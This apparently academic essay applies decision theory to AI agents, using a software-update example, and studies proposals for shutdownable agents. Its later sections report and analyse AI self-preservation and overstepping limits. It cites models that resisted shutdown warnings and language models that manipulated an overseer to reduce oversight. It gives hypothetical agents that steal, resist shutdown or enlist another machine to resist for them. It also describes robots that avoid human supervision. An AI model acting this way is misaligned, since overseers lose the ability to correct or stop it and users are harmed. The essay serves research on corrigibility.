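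An example from Savage, which Dubois and colleagues reuse, shows the effect on decisions. A cook has broken five eggs into a bowl for an omelette, and a sixth egg may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a separate cup first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl is best if the egg is fresh, and throwing it away is best if it is rotten. The cup is second best in both cases, since it only adds some washing-up. A cook who follows the pairwise rule uses the bowl if he thinks the egg is more likely fresh and throws it away if he thinks it is more likely rotten. If he has no opinion, all three acts tie. He never has a positive reason to use the cup, though most people would choose it when in serious doubt.

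In *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003) add postulates of unanimity and anonymity to the ordinal condition and transitive strict preference. The agent's belief must then be a necessity measure, unique except for changes of scale that keep the order. A designer who starts with two orderings and insists on consistency must therefore use possibility theory, whether or not it suits the agent's evidence.

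### The parallel with Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved that when voters rank at least three candidates, only a dictatorship can combine their rankings into a group ranking that meets three conditions. The group ranking must be complete and transitive for all possible votes, agree with the voters whenever they are unanimous, and order any two candidates based only on how the voters rank those two. The ordinal condition on an agent has the same form as the third condition, with states in place of voters and acts in place of candidates. The agent's preference between two acts must depend only on which act does better in each state.

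Fargier and Perny prove the corresponding result for acts. They assume that strict preference is transitive and that at least three consequences differ in rank, but they allow indifference to be intransitive and some acts to be unranked. There is then exactly one *predominant event*. If one act is better than another in every state of this event, the agent prefers it, whatever the two acts yield in other states. If an act is better in even one state of the event, the agent can't strictly prefer the other act. Political theorists call a group of voters an oligarchy when it decides the outcome if its members agree and each member has a veto.

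The size of the predominant event determines how the agent fails. If all three states of the update are equally possible, the event contains all of them, and the agent prefers one act to another only if the other act does better in no state. Installing, testing and waiting each do best in some state, so the agent has no preference among them. If a sound update is more plausible than either fault, the predominant event contains only that state, and the agent installs. No intermediate setting lets the agent weigh a likely benefit against a less likely harm.

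Requiring complete and fully transitive preferences makes the result stricter. The agent must then rank all states that matter by plausibility without ties, so it cannot represent two states as equally plausible. It compares acts in the most plausible state, then in the next if the acts tie, and so on. Even if the requirement is relaxed so that the agent only has to avoid cyclic preferences, some state still has an absolute veto.

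Dubois and Fargier, in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, describe such criteria as either indecisive or too adventurous. They set out to make qualitative decision theory work, so their criticism is more convincing than the same complaint from a defender of expected utility.

### Naming a target

Under the ordinal condition, the agent may use only the direct comparison of two acts. Fargier and Perny suggest relaxing this condition by adding a reference point. The owner names a target, and the agent prefers the act more likely to reach it.

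Suppose the target is a result at least as good as a minor fault found in testing, which has utility 6 in the original table. Testing reaches it if the update is sound or has a minor fault. Installing reaches it only if the update is sound, and waiting never does. The agent therefore tests, provided it gives a minor fault any weight. No cycle can arise as long as the plausibility ordering is transitive, because each act now corresponds to a single event, that of reaching the target.

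This rule needs no link between the two scales, and it can choose the cautious middle option. But the choice depends heavily on the target. The agent waits if the owner lowers the target to the result of waiting, and installs if she raises it to the best consequence. The rule also ignores differences between outcomes on the same side of the target, so a near miss counts as being as bad as losing the machine. It suits an owner who has a real threshold in mind, such as "the machine must work tomorrow morning".

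Fargier and Perny also describe a version without a chosen target. One act ranks at least as high as another if, for every possible level, it is at least as likely to reach that level. This comparison is safer but often gives no answer. For example, installing is more likely than testing to reach the best consequence but less likely to avoid the worst, so the agent leaves the two unranked.

### A shared scale and the drowning effect

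The designer can also put plausibility and utility on one scale, as the rules of possibility theory do. The pessimistic rule then ranks all acts completely and transitively, and it can choose testing. But the designer has to justify linking the two scales and accept that many different acts will tie.

Suppose the grades again run from 0 to 4, and the three states have possibilities of 4, 2 and 1. Installing has utility grades (4, 2, 0). Making a full backup first raises the grade for a serious fault from 0 to 3, so the grades become (4, 2, 3). Backing up first is never worse and sometimes better. Yet both acts have a pessimistic value of 2, because the minor fault sets the minimum in each case. Even a backup that raised the last grade to 4 would leave the value at 2.

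In the *drowning effect*, the state that sets the minimum hides every difference between acts in the other states. This violates the sure-thing principle. The acts (4, 2, 4) and (4, 2, 0) tie at 2, but raising the grade they share for a minor fault from 2 to 4 would change their values to 4 and 3.

A scale with more grades would reduce the number of ties, but people can't use very many grades reliably. *Relationships between qualitative and quantitative scales for aggregation operations* points out that an agent of this kind has only as many classes of equivalent acts as levels of value. With five grades and three states, there are 125 possible acts, and 55 of them have a pessimistic value of 2 under the possibilities above.

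### Refinements that lead back to expected utility

One simple repair is to use the optimistic rule to break ties in the pessimistic one. Weng studies this combination, along with a more discriminating criterion, in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*. The combination ranks installing above waiting, since both have a pessimistic value of 2 but installing has an optimistic value of 4 and waiting has one of 2. It does not separate installing with a backup from installing without one, because both have an optimistic value of 4.

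A more thorough method, *leximin*, compares the worst results first, then the second worst if those tie, and so on. It still fails to account for the backup when applied to the terms of the pessimistic formula, because the term for a serious fault is the larger of 4 − 1 and the utility grade, which is 3 whether that grade is 0 or 3. The refinement must also compare the values within each term.

To do this, the agent keeps the utility grade and 4 minus the possibility for each state, and writes the larger number first. It compares two pairs by their larger numbers and uses the smaller ones to break ties. It then lists each act's pairs from worst to best and compares the lists from the start. Installing with a backup gives (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 0), while installing without one gives (2, 2), (3, 0), (4, 0). The lists first differ in the second place, where (3, 3) ranks above (3, 0), so the agent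 prefers installing with a backup.

This procedure uses only comparisons, but Fargier and Sabbadin (2003) show in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* that refining possibilistic rules to respect every improvement leads to special kinds of expected utility. The numbers must be so far apart that no collection of lesser considerations can outweigh a greater one. The following numbers work for the update example, where the shortfall of a consequence is 4 minus its grade.

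| Possibility or shortfall | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the state, or cost of the consequence | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0 |

For each state, the agent multiplies the weight by the cost. It then adds the results and chooses the act with the lowest total.

| Act | Utility grades | Pessimistic value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | (3, 3, 1) | 3 | 0.00000011 |
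| Install with a backup | (4, 2, 3) | 2 | 0.00000100 |
| Install without a backup | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.00000110 |
| Wait | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 0.00100100 |

Testing still comes first, and the three acts that tied now have a definite order. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the agent probabilities of about 0.999 for a sound update, 0.001 for a minor fault and one in ten million for a serious fault. With costs as negative utilities, it is a standard expected-utility agent, so it satisfies the sure-thing principle and never ignores an improvement in a state it considers possible.

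Fargier and Sabbadin stress that such utilities remain qualitative in spirit. The particular numbers are indeed unimportant, since replacing the powers of ten in the table with the same powers of a hundred would leave all 125 acts in the same order. But the large ratios between the numbers matter, and nobody asked the owner about them. In the table, the worst consequence is ten times as bad as the next one up, which is a hundred times as bad as the one above that. If she thinks a minor fault is half as likely as a sound update, these numbers misrepresent her badly. The refinement also keeps the link between the two scales, so it removes the ties without making the grades easier to justify.

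Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues find in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees* that the earlier refinements do not overcome the lack of discrimination between options in decisions with several stages. They extend the lexicographic method to these decisions, and the extended method also has an expected-utility form.

### Lehmann's infinitesimal probabilities

Lehmann's postulates drop completeness and P4, but they do not make the agent purely ordinal. They let preferences depend on more than which act does better in each state, so the results about oligarchies and dictators do not apply.

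One model of his postulates uses nonstandard numbers, which include *infinitesimals*, to represent events that are negligible but not impossible. A positive infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. An extremely remote event can have an infinitesimal probability, and only the impossible event has probability zero. The agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility but is indifferent if the difference is infinitesimal.

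Suppose the update is sound with probability 0.7, has a serious fault with infinitesimal probability ε, and has a minor fault with the remaining probability, 0.3 − ε. With the original utilities, the expected utility of installing is infinitesimally below 8.2 and that of testing is infinitesimally below 6.7, so the agent plans to install. If it learns before acting that the fault is serious, the probability of a serious fault becomes 1 and the agent waits. An agent that had given a serious fault probability zero could not have applied Bayes' rule to this news.

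Unlike a possibility measure, this model lets ordinary risks accumulate. A thousand faults, each with a one-in-a-thousand probability, can make a failure likely, while a thousand infinitesimal risks still add up to an infinitesimal. The designer can therefore reserve strict priority for differences that are practically unlimited and use ordinary arithmetic for the rest. But she needs numbers for the non-negligible probabilities and utilities, so the model doesn't help an owner who has only comparisons.

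Lehmann's postulates also allow a very different agent, which orders all states by plausibility and considers only the most plausible one consistent with its evidence. The postulates therefore don't protect a designer against the recklessness of the pairwise rule. They allow a better agent, but the designer still has to specify it.

Utilities can also be infinitely large or small. If losing the owner's files is infinitely worse than any delay, and the probabilities are ordinary numbers, the agent first minimizes the chance of losing the files and considers delays only to break ties. Unlike maximin, this rule distinguishes a large chance of the worst outcome from a small one.

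### When orderings are enough

Orderings are enough when one act is at least as good as every other in every state, since the agent then needs no beliefs. They are also enough when the owner cares only whether the agent succeeds or fails. With only these two grades, the pairwise rule under a probability measure ranks acts by their chance of success, exactly as expected utility does. The results about oligarchies require at least three grades, so they don't apply to such an agent. For example, an agent choosing which of several servers to download a file from faces this kind of decision if the file either arrives intact or has to be fetched again.

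With more grades, comparisons of order alone can still settle many simple choices. Welch (2017), in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty*, considers two acts, each with one favourable state. The first act's favourable state may be more plausible than the second's, equally plausible or less plausible, and its outcome may be better, equal or worse. If nothing else separates the acts, seven of the nine combinations have a clear answer, including one tie. The other two are undecided because plausibility favours one act and utility favours the other.

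Welch applies this approach to Kant's case of a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. A lie saves the victim if the murderer believes what he is told, and the truth saves the victim if he doesn't. Since the good outcome is the same either way, someone who cares only about saving the victim needs to know only whether belief or disbelief is more plausible. Welch recommends such comparisons only where better information is missing.

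The two undecided combinations matter most for an agent able to do serious harm. The update will probably go well, which favors installing it, but a failure would be very bad, which favors waiting. An ordering of states and an ordering of consequences don't determine how to weigh these considerations against each other. A purely ordinal agent is good enough for reversible choices whose stakes are similar in size in every state. The update agent needs at least one more fact from its owner, such as how likely a serious fault would have to be before she would rather wait.

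## How an agent chooses when some options are left unranked

If the update agent ranks one act above another only when beliefs A and B agree, it can't rank installing, testing and waiting against each other, but it still has to choose one. An agent with a complete ranking can take the best act, but when the ranking has gaps there may be no best act, so the designer has to add a rule for choosing.

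A carelessly written program will contain such a rule by accident. A loop that replaces its current act only when it finds a better one will return whichever of the three comes first in the list. A loop that replaces its current act whenever the next one is not ranked lower can do more harm. Suppose the list contains an improved way of installing, then waiting, then ordinary installing. The loop moves from improved installing to waiting because the two are unranked, and from waiting to ordinary installing for the same reason. It then returns ordinary installing, which is worse than the improved installing it started with.

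### Maximality and E-admissibility

*Maximality* keeps every act that no other act on the menu beats. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces the rule to Robert Aumann's 1962 work. *E-admissibility* keeps every act that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability measure in the agent's credal set. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits this rule to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Both rules reduce to maximizing expected utility if the credal set has only one member.

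With beliefs A and B, maximality keeps all three acts. E-admissibility keeps installing, which is best on A, and waiting, which is best on B, but drops testing. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that under maximality the probability measure that supports an act may change with each rival, whereas E-admissibility needs one measure that supports the act against all its rivals. Testing beats installing on B and waiting on A, but it is not best on either.

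The result changes if the credal set also contains the mixtures of A and B. If A has weight λ, the expected utilities are 3.2 + 4.6λ for installing, 4.7 + 1.7λ for testing and 5 for waiting. Testing is best when λ lies between about 0.18 and 0.52, so it becomes E-admissible. Adding mixtures does not affect maximality or maxmin expected utility, so a designer who switches from either rule to E-admissibility must newly decide whether to include them. If the agent has no basis for weighting its two sources, it seems right to include the mixtures, since each one is a possible weighting. Without them, the agent rejects testing because it ranks second under both A and B, although it is a sensible compromise between the two.

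The two rules can still disagree when mixtures of the beliefs are included. Suppose the only available test is slow, and its utility is 1 lower than that of ordinary testing in every state. Its expected utilities are 5.4 on A and 3.7 on B. Neither installing nor waiting beats it on both beliefs, so it is maximal, but it does not have the highest expected utility on any mixture of them. Tossing a fair coin to choose between installing and waiting would have higher expected utilities on both beliefs, 6.4 on A and 4.1 on B. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) uses a similar example to suggest that such an act should perhaps not count as optimal. The two rules agree when there are only two acts, or when the agent may randomize among its acts.

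But preferring the coin toss is odd. The agent prefers neither installing nor waiting to the slow test, so whichever way the coin lands, it will have an act that it doesn't prefer to the one it gave up. This violates a principle called Negative Dominance, which requires an agent that prefers one gamble to another to prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, they can't satisfy both this principle and von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. An agent that compares pairs of expected utilities satisfies independence but violates Negative Dominance.

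*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives axioms that characterize each rule exactly, so a designer can use them to justify either one. Maximality is easier to program because it only compares acts two at a time. E-admissibility with mixtures requires the agent to search for a suitable measure for each act, which it can do by linear programming. Either rule may return several acts, so the agent also needs a way to pick one, such as asking its owner, taking the act that is easiest to undo or choosing at random.

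### Gaps and ties

Suppose the agent finds a way to install the update (N⁺) that is better than ordinary installing (N) by 0.1 in every state. N⁺ beats N, with expected utilities of 7.9 on belief A and 3.3 on belief B. Waiting (W) has an expected utility of 5 on both beliefs, so it remains unranked against both N and N⁺. If N and W had been tied, the improvement would have put N⁺ ahead of W.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) uses this test to define two ways of lacking a preference between options. An agent is *indifferent* between two options if it lacks a preference between them and any improvement or worsening of either would create one. It has a *preferential gap* if it lacks a preference and some improvement or worsening would still leave it without one. The gap between N and W is limited in size, because installing would beat waiting on both beliefs if it became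 better by more than 1.8 in every state.

It is easy to confuse indifference with incompleteness in code. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that Savage discussed the difficulty of telling them apart and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". That relation is always complete, because at least one of any two options is not preferred to the other. But it isn't transitive when some options are unranked. N⁺ is not preferred to W, and W is not preferred to N, yet N⁺ is preferred to N. Many sorting routines treat two items as equal when neither comes first, and they rely on the transitivity that fails here. A comparison function should therefore be able to return "unranked" as well as "better", "worse" and "tied". It may also need to record why a comparison is missing. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists lack of time and the amount of computation required among the possible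 reasons, and an agent can fill those gaps by computing for longer.

### The money pump and four replies

The standard objection to gaps is that they expose the agent to a money pump. Suppose the agent has N⁺ and a trader offers W in exchange. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers N for W, and the agent may accept again. If it does, it ends up with N, which is worse than N⁺ in every state. Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, this agent doesn't prefer to make either trade, but its preferences permit both.

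The simplest reply is to refuse any swap without a positive reason, as already suggested for ties. The agent then has to remember only what it currently has, but it may miss a free gain. Suppose it has N and could trade it for W, and then trade W for N⁺, both for free. It refuses the first trade and so never gets N⁺. Thornley also points out that in some choices no option is the obvious status quo.

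An agent with foresight could instead avoid any step that might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off. Looking ahead from N⁺, it would see that accepting W might lead to N, and refuse. But a longer series of offers can exploit this caution. Suppose the agent has N and receives the following offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. N with 0.1 taken off in every state
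2. N with 0.2 taken off
3. W
4. W with 0.1 taken off

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps N. At the fourth offer, N and the worsened W are unranked, so it might choose either. At the third offer, refusing W might therefore lead to the worsened W and can't lead to anything better than W, so the agent would accept W. At the second offer, N less 0.2 and the W it expects to accept next are unranked, so it might choose either. At the first offer, refusing might therefore lead to N less 0.2 and can't lead to anything better than N less 0.1. The agent accepts the first offer and loses 0.1 in every state, although it could have kept N by refusing every offer.

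A third reply is that the agent should never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In the original pump, an agent that has given up N⁺ for W refuses N. In the longer series, an agent that has refused W would not accept a worsened W, and one that has refused N less 0.1 would not accept N less 0.2. If the agent knows it will follow this rule, it has no reason to accept the first offer. The agent needs a log of the options it has turned down, though it can delete any that are worse than another in the log. The log must survive restarts and be available to any copy of the agent that continues its work. Without foresight, the agent might still reach a point where every remaining option is worse than one it turned down.

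The fourth reply is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan at the start and sticking to it. The agent must be able to list its possible plans and remember the one it chose. The main problem, according to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), is whether people are psychologically capable of this. A program can store its plan, but it also needs a way to handle unforeseen offers. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule of this kind, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

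| Reply | Memory needed | Foresight needed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what you have unless offered better | Current option | None | Misses some free gains |
| Avoid steps that can only make things worse | None | All later offers | A longer series of offers exploits it |
| Never choose worse than an option turned down | Log of options turned down | None for simple swaps | Can run out of allowed options |
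| Make a plan and stick to it | The plan | All available plans | Unforeseen offers |

Critics object that the last two replies make a choice depend on the past. They say that if only N and W are available now, it shouldn't matter that the agent once had N⁺. The money-pump argument needs this premise, which Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* calls likely false. His later paper adds that a designer needn't settle whether such an agent is irrational, because it's enough that the agent can be built. That seems right for a program whose memory is reliable.

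A more serious worry is that an agent that avoids exploitation this way no longer has preference gaps in any useful sense. In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent whose strategy is not dominated by another must be maximizing some utility function. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic of Petersen's rule argued that once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replied, with an equivalent example, that an agent choosing from N, N⁺ and W might pick W on one occasion and N⁺ on another, which a fixed strict preference between the two would rule out. His reply shows that the agent's preferences remain incomplete, but the critic is right that an arbitrary early choice can constrain everything the agent does later in the same run. If the gap exists because the owner hasn't decided between the options,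 the agent should ask her before making that choice.

### Forcing a person to choose

Gaps in a person's preferences cause a different problem for a machine that learns from her choices. Benavoli and colleagues study a person who is fully rational but has two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂, perhaps one for money and one for company policy. She prefers one option to another only if it does better on both. When she must choose between options she can't compare, she picks the one with the higher weighted sum wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂. She can't keep the weight w perfectly steady, so the model draws it anew for each choice from a beta distribution with mean t and strength s, where a larger s makes the weight vary less.

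Let d₁ be how much higher option x scores than option y on ν₁, and let d₂ be the same difference on ν₂. For large s, the probability that she picks x is

$$P(x\text{ over }y)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1+(1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right),\qquad \tau^2=\frac{t(1-t)}{s},$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is the average difference between the options. The denominator measures how much her answers vary, and it is large when the two utilities pull in opposite directions.

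For example, suppose the owner's two utilities for installing, waiting and improved installing are the pairs (7.8, 3.2), (5, 5) and (7.9, 3.3), with t = 0.5 and s = 50. Installing scores 2.8 higher than waiting on one utility and 1.8 lower on the other, an average advantage of 0.5. She picks installing over waiting about 94 per cent of the time. Improved installing has an average advantage of only 0.1 over ordinary installing, but she always picks it because it's better on both utilities. A learner that assumes one utility function and the same amount of random error for every pair would predict more reversals in the second comparison than in the first.

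These reversals matter because the machine, a robot in the model, can carry out a new act, do nothing or defer to her. A robot that ignores its uncertainty won't defer to someone who seems to make errors, because her mistakes can only reduce the value of the result. After learning from forced choices, it will therefore avoid supervision by a person who is in fact rational. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility function and 30 noisy preferences each, robots that used only a point estimate of that function never deferred, while those that represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

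Benavoli and colleagues remove the problem by letting the person answer "incomparable" and having the robot learn both utilities. They show that a learner can approximately recover two hidden utilities, up to changes of scale that keep the order, from 100 choices among 60 options. They then prove that deferring to a rational person is never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain about her utilities. If she makes errors, a robot that is certain of her utilities always does better by not deferring. For an uncertain robot, whether deferring is better depends on the case.

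The proof assumes that the robot's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, that both share the same prior over her utilities, that she reports her choices honestly and without any loss of utility, and that she keeps the status quo unless the new act is better. Even then, the robot may not always defer, because deferring can be undominated without being the only undominated option. Suppose the robot proposes an act that is better than the status quo on ν₁ and worse on ν₂. If it defers, she keeps the status quo. Acting alone leads to a result that is incomparable with the status quo, so that option isn't dominated either. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then stays undecided and takes no action. A real program needs an explicit rule for this case, and the safe one is to defer whenever deferring is not dominated.

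### Lacking a preference about shutdown

Thornley uses gaps for a different problem, building an agent that pursues its goals competently but doesn't resist being shut down. An agent with complete preferences will allow shutdown without seeking it only if it is exactly indifferent between a longer and a shorter run. The slightest improvement to either run breaks the tie and gives the agent a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Because a gap survives slight improvements, Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposed training agents to have no preference between any two *trajectories*, or possible runs of the agent, that end in shutdown after different lengths of time. The agent may still have preferences between trajectories of the same length. Thornley now calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). Unlike the gap between installing and waiting,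 this one persists however much better or worse either trajectory becomes.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley argues that a POST agent still wouldn't resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, whatever it does. Resisting shutdown changes the probabilities of the possible lengths but doesn't rule any of them out, so the agent is choosing between lotteries over the same set of lengths. For such choices he adds the principle that an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. For instance, a customer with no preference among the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel would not bribe the seller to bias the spin.

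Thornley proves from these conditions that the agent is *neutral*, meaning that it never accepts a loss to shift probability between different lengths. In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can either allow shutdown or resist it with effort that could have made one more paperclip.

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Probability of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
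|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length and finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both columns. It therefore allows shutdown, even though nobody would want it to have this goal.

Neutrality leaves two actions unranked if each is better for some length. Thornley therefore adds conditions that lead to a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent adds up the expected utility it would get at each length, without weighting by how likely its action makes each length. It behaves like someone who is sure that nothing she does can change when she will die, but who still invests for the future. If one action earns $1 at once and another earns $3 at the next step, the totals across the two lengths are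 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

Neutrality+ makes the agent's preferences complete over lotteries that share the same lengths, so once the agent is in use it no longer has the gaps that the money pump depends on. But Neutrality+ violates independence, which makes the agent vulnerable to other money pumps. Thornley replies that it would be difficult for the agent to change its own preferences to avoid them, and that doing so would use up resources.

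### Training agents to satisfy POST

To train such agents, Thornley and his colleagues use a reward scheme called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays many rounds of the same small game, in which it collects coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns the reward

$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect at that length. Suppose λ = 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds, its third-round reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses long again and by about 1.11 if it chooses short. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate on purpose. Its best policy is to choose a length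 at random, with equal probability for each, and then collect as much as possible.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this with very simple agents in a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the game and tested it on 1,000 more. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. *Neutrality* measures how random the agent's choice of length is, and is 1 when it chooses two lengths equally often.

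| Agent | Usefulness with ordinary reward | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 |

Agents with the ordinary reward scored 0 on neutrality in every case. They were more useful than the DReST agents on the training grids but less useful on the new ones, perhaps because randomness in the DReST agents' policies reduced overfitting. The results show that the training method works in small games and carries over to new ones.

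These results are weaker evidence about shutdown. Cullen and colleagues gave the language models 100 prompts in which they could gain more by influencing a human overseer, but doing so would reduce oversight. The model with ordinary training influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. The drop is large, but 47 per cent is about what one would expect from a model choosing between two options at random. Thornley's theory predicts that a neutral agent will reliably refuse to give anything up for a longer run, and a model that influences its overseer in nearly half of all cases doesn't behave that way. Cullen and colleagues leave testing for Neutrality+ in uncertain environments to future work. They also acknowledge that training an agent to satisfy POST robustly might be as hard as aligning it with human preferences.

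### Objections to the proposal

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that POST agents incur a high "safety tax" in lost performance. He compares their reasoning to that of a tax dodger who notes that he'll be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. A POST agent collects as many coins as it can for each length but ignores that it could choose the length with more coins. The usefulness score does not measure this loss. On a prompt with coins worth 2 for a short run and 4 for a long one, the ordinary language model always gets 4. The DReST model chose the long run in 436 of 1,000 tests, which would give it an average of about 2.9, yet both models have a perfect score. The loss would grow without limit as the long run offered more coins.

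Thornley replies to this type of argument that the tax dodger prefers staying out of jail, while a POST agent has no preference for a longer run. This defends the agent's consistency, but the owner may well want the longer run. Cullen and colleagues accept that measuring usefulness by expected coins would be closer to the word's ordinary meaning, but they reject that measure because it would reward agents for preferring longer runs. Whether the loss of usefulness is worth accepting therefore depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad considers the evidence thin. In an experiment he discusses, three leading models from 2025 kept working after a shutdown warning in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4.

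Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 either way if it avoids early shutdown. Working makes early shutdown 1 per cent likely, and stealing makes it 99 per cent likely. Working earns $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. This is a good reply for mistakes that people can tolerate once. An agent that wipes a customer's only copy of her files will also let her switch it off, but switching it off won't restore them.

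A neutral agent might still resist shutdown in some cases. If it resists and survives, it may take this as evidence that it is powerful and can achieve more than it thought. In the paperclip example, suppose it would then expect 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is now better for the longer run, so neutrality alone doesn't settle the choice, and Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley expects such an agent to resist with as little effort as possible, because surviving that way would be even better evidence of power, and such weak resistance would rarely succeed. An agent might also arrange in advance for another machine to resist on its behalf, but only if the agent learns that it is likely to do well. This would make long runs more common in the cases where it expects to do well, and so raise its expected utility given a long run. Thornley replies that such arrangements take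 resources, and that the agent won't favour them if they take enough. A designer who relies on these replies therefore has to ensure that resistance takes substantial resources, for example by limiting the agent's ability to start other programs.

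## Giving one goal strict priority over another

*Lexicographic utility* can express an owner's rule that no convenience justifies any risk to her files. It gives each outcome a list of numbers in order of priority, and a later number matters only when all the earlier ones tie. Real-valued utilities can't express this rule. Leaving options unranked doesn't express it either, because the owner has a definite view about every pair.

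### Hausner's theorem

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed what remains of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, build on his theorem. It states that an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and independent if and only if some function u gives each outcome o a vector of real numbers such that

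$$p\succsim q\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{o}p(o)\,u(o)\ \ge_{\text{lex}}\ \sum_{o}q(o)\,u(o).$$

The symbol ≥ with the subscript "lex" means that the two vectors are equal or that the left one is larger in the first place where they differ. The agent still averages utilities by probability, but separately for each place. If continuity also holds, one place is enough. A finite set of outcomes needs only finitely many places. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) treats a general case that may need infinitely many. It also mentions that von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility.

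An agent that gives one goal strict priority over another stays close to the classical theory. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* lists lexicographic orderings among the proposals that keep independence and reject only continuity. In the GEU template, values are pairs of real numbers, ⊗ multiplies both utilities in a pair by the probability, and ⊕ adds pairs place by place. The order on V compares the first numbers and uses the second numbers to break ties. The resulting lexicographic agent satisfies all of Savage's postulates except P6.

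The designer may multiply the scores in any place by a positive number without changing the agent's choices. She may also add any multiple of an earlier place to a later one, such as a thousand times the safety score to the convenience score. This doesn't change the choices either, because the agent compares convenience only when safety ties, and then the same amount has been added to both options. The theory therefore doesn't define how much convenience the files are worth, and the owner never has to specify it.

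No function can rank the options this way by giving each one a real number, even if the numbers aren't expected utilities. Suppose one did, with better options getting higher numbers. For each probability x that the files survive, take two options with that probability, one more convenient than the other. They get different numbers, which have an interval between them. The intervals for different values of x can't overlap, because both options with the higher x rank above both options with the lower x. Each interval contains a fraction, so every x would need a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

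A program stores only finitely many probabilities, so in practice a large enough weight on safety would give it strict priority. If every probability is a multiple of one millionth and expected convenience varies by at most 10, any weight above ten million works. But once the agent multiplies the probabilities of two successive steps, differences can be as small as one trillionth, so the weight has to exceed ten trillion, and it is simpler to store safety and convenience as two separate numbers.

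### An outcome that is infinitely bad

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many places the agent needs or what they measure. Shakerinava and colleagues settle this for an agent with one kind of disaster to avoid. They write o† for the disaster and call their main axiom *Safety First*. For all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes, and every ε above zero,

$$\varepsilon\,o^{\dagger}+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\ \prec\ q.$$

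Any chance of the disaster, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Continuity still holds among the safe lotteries.

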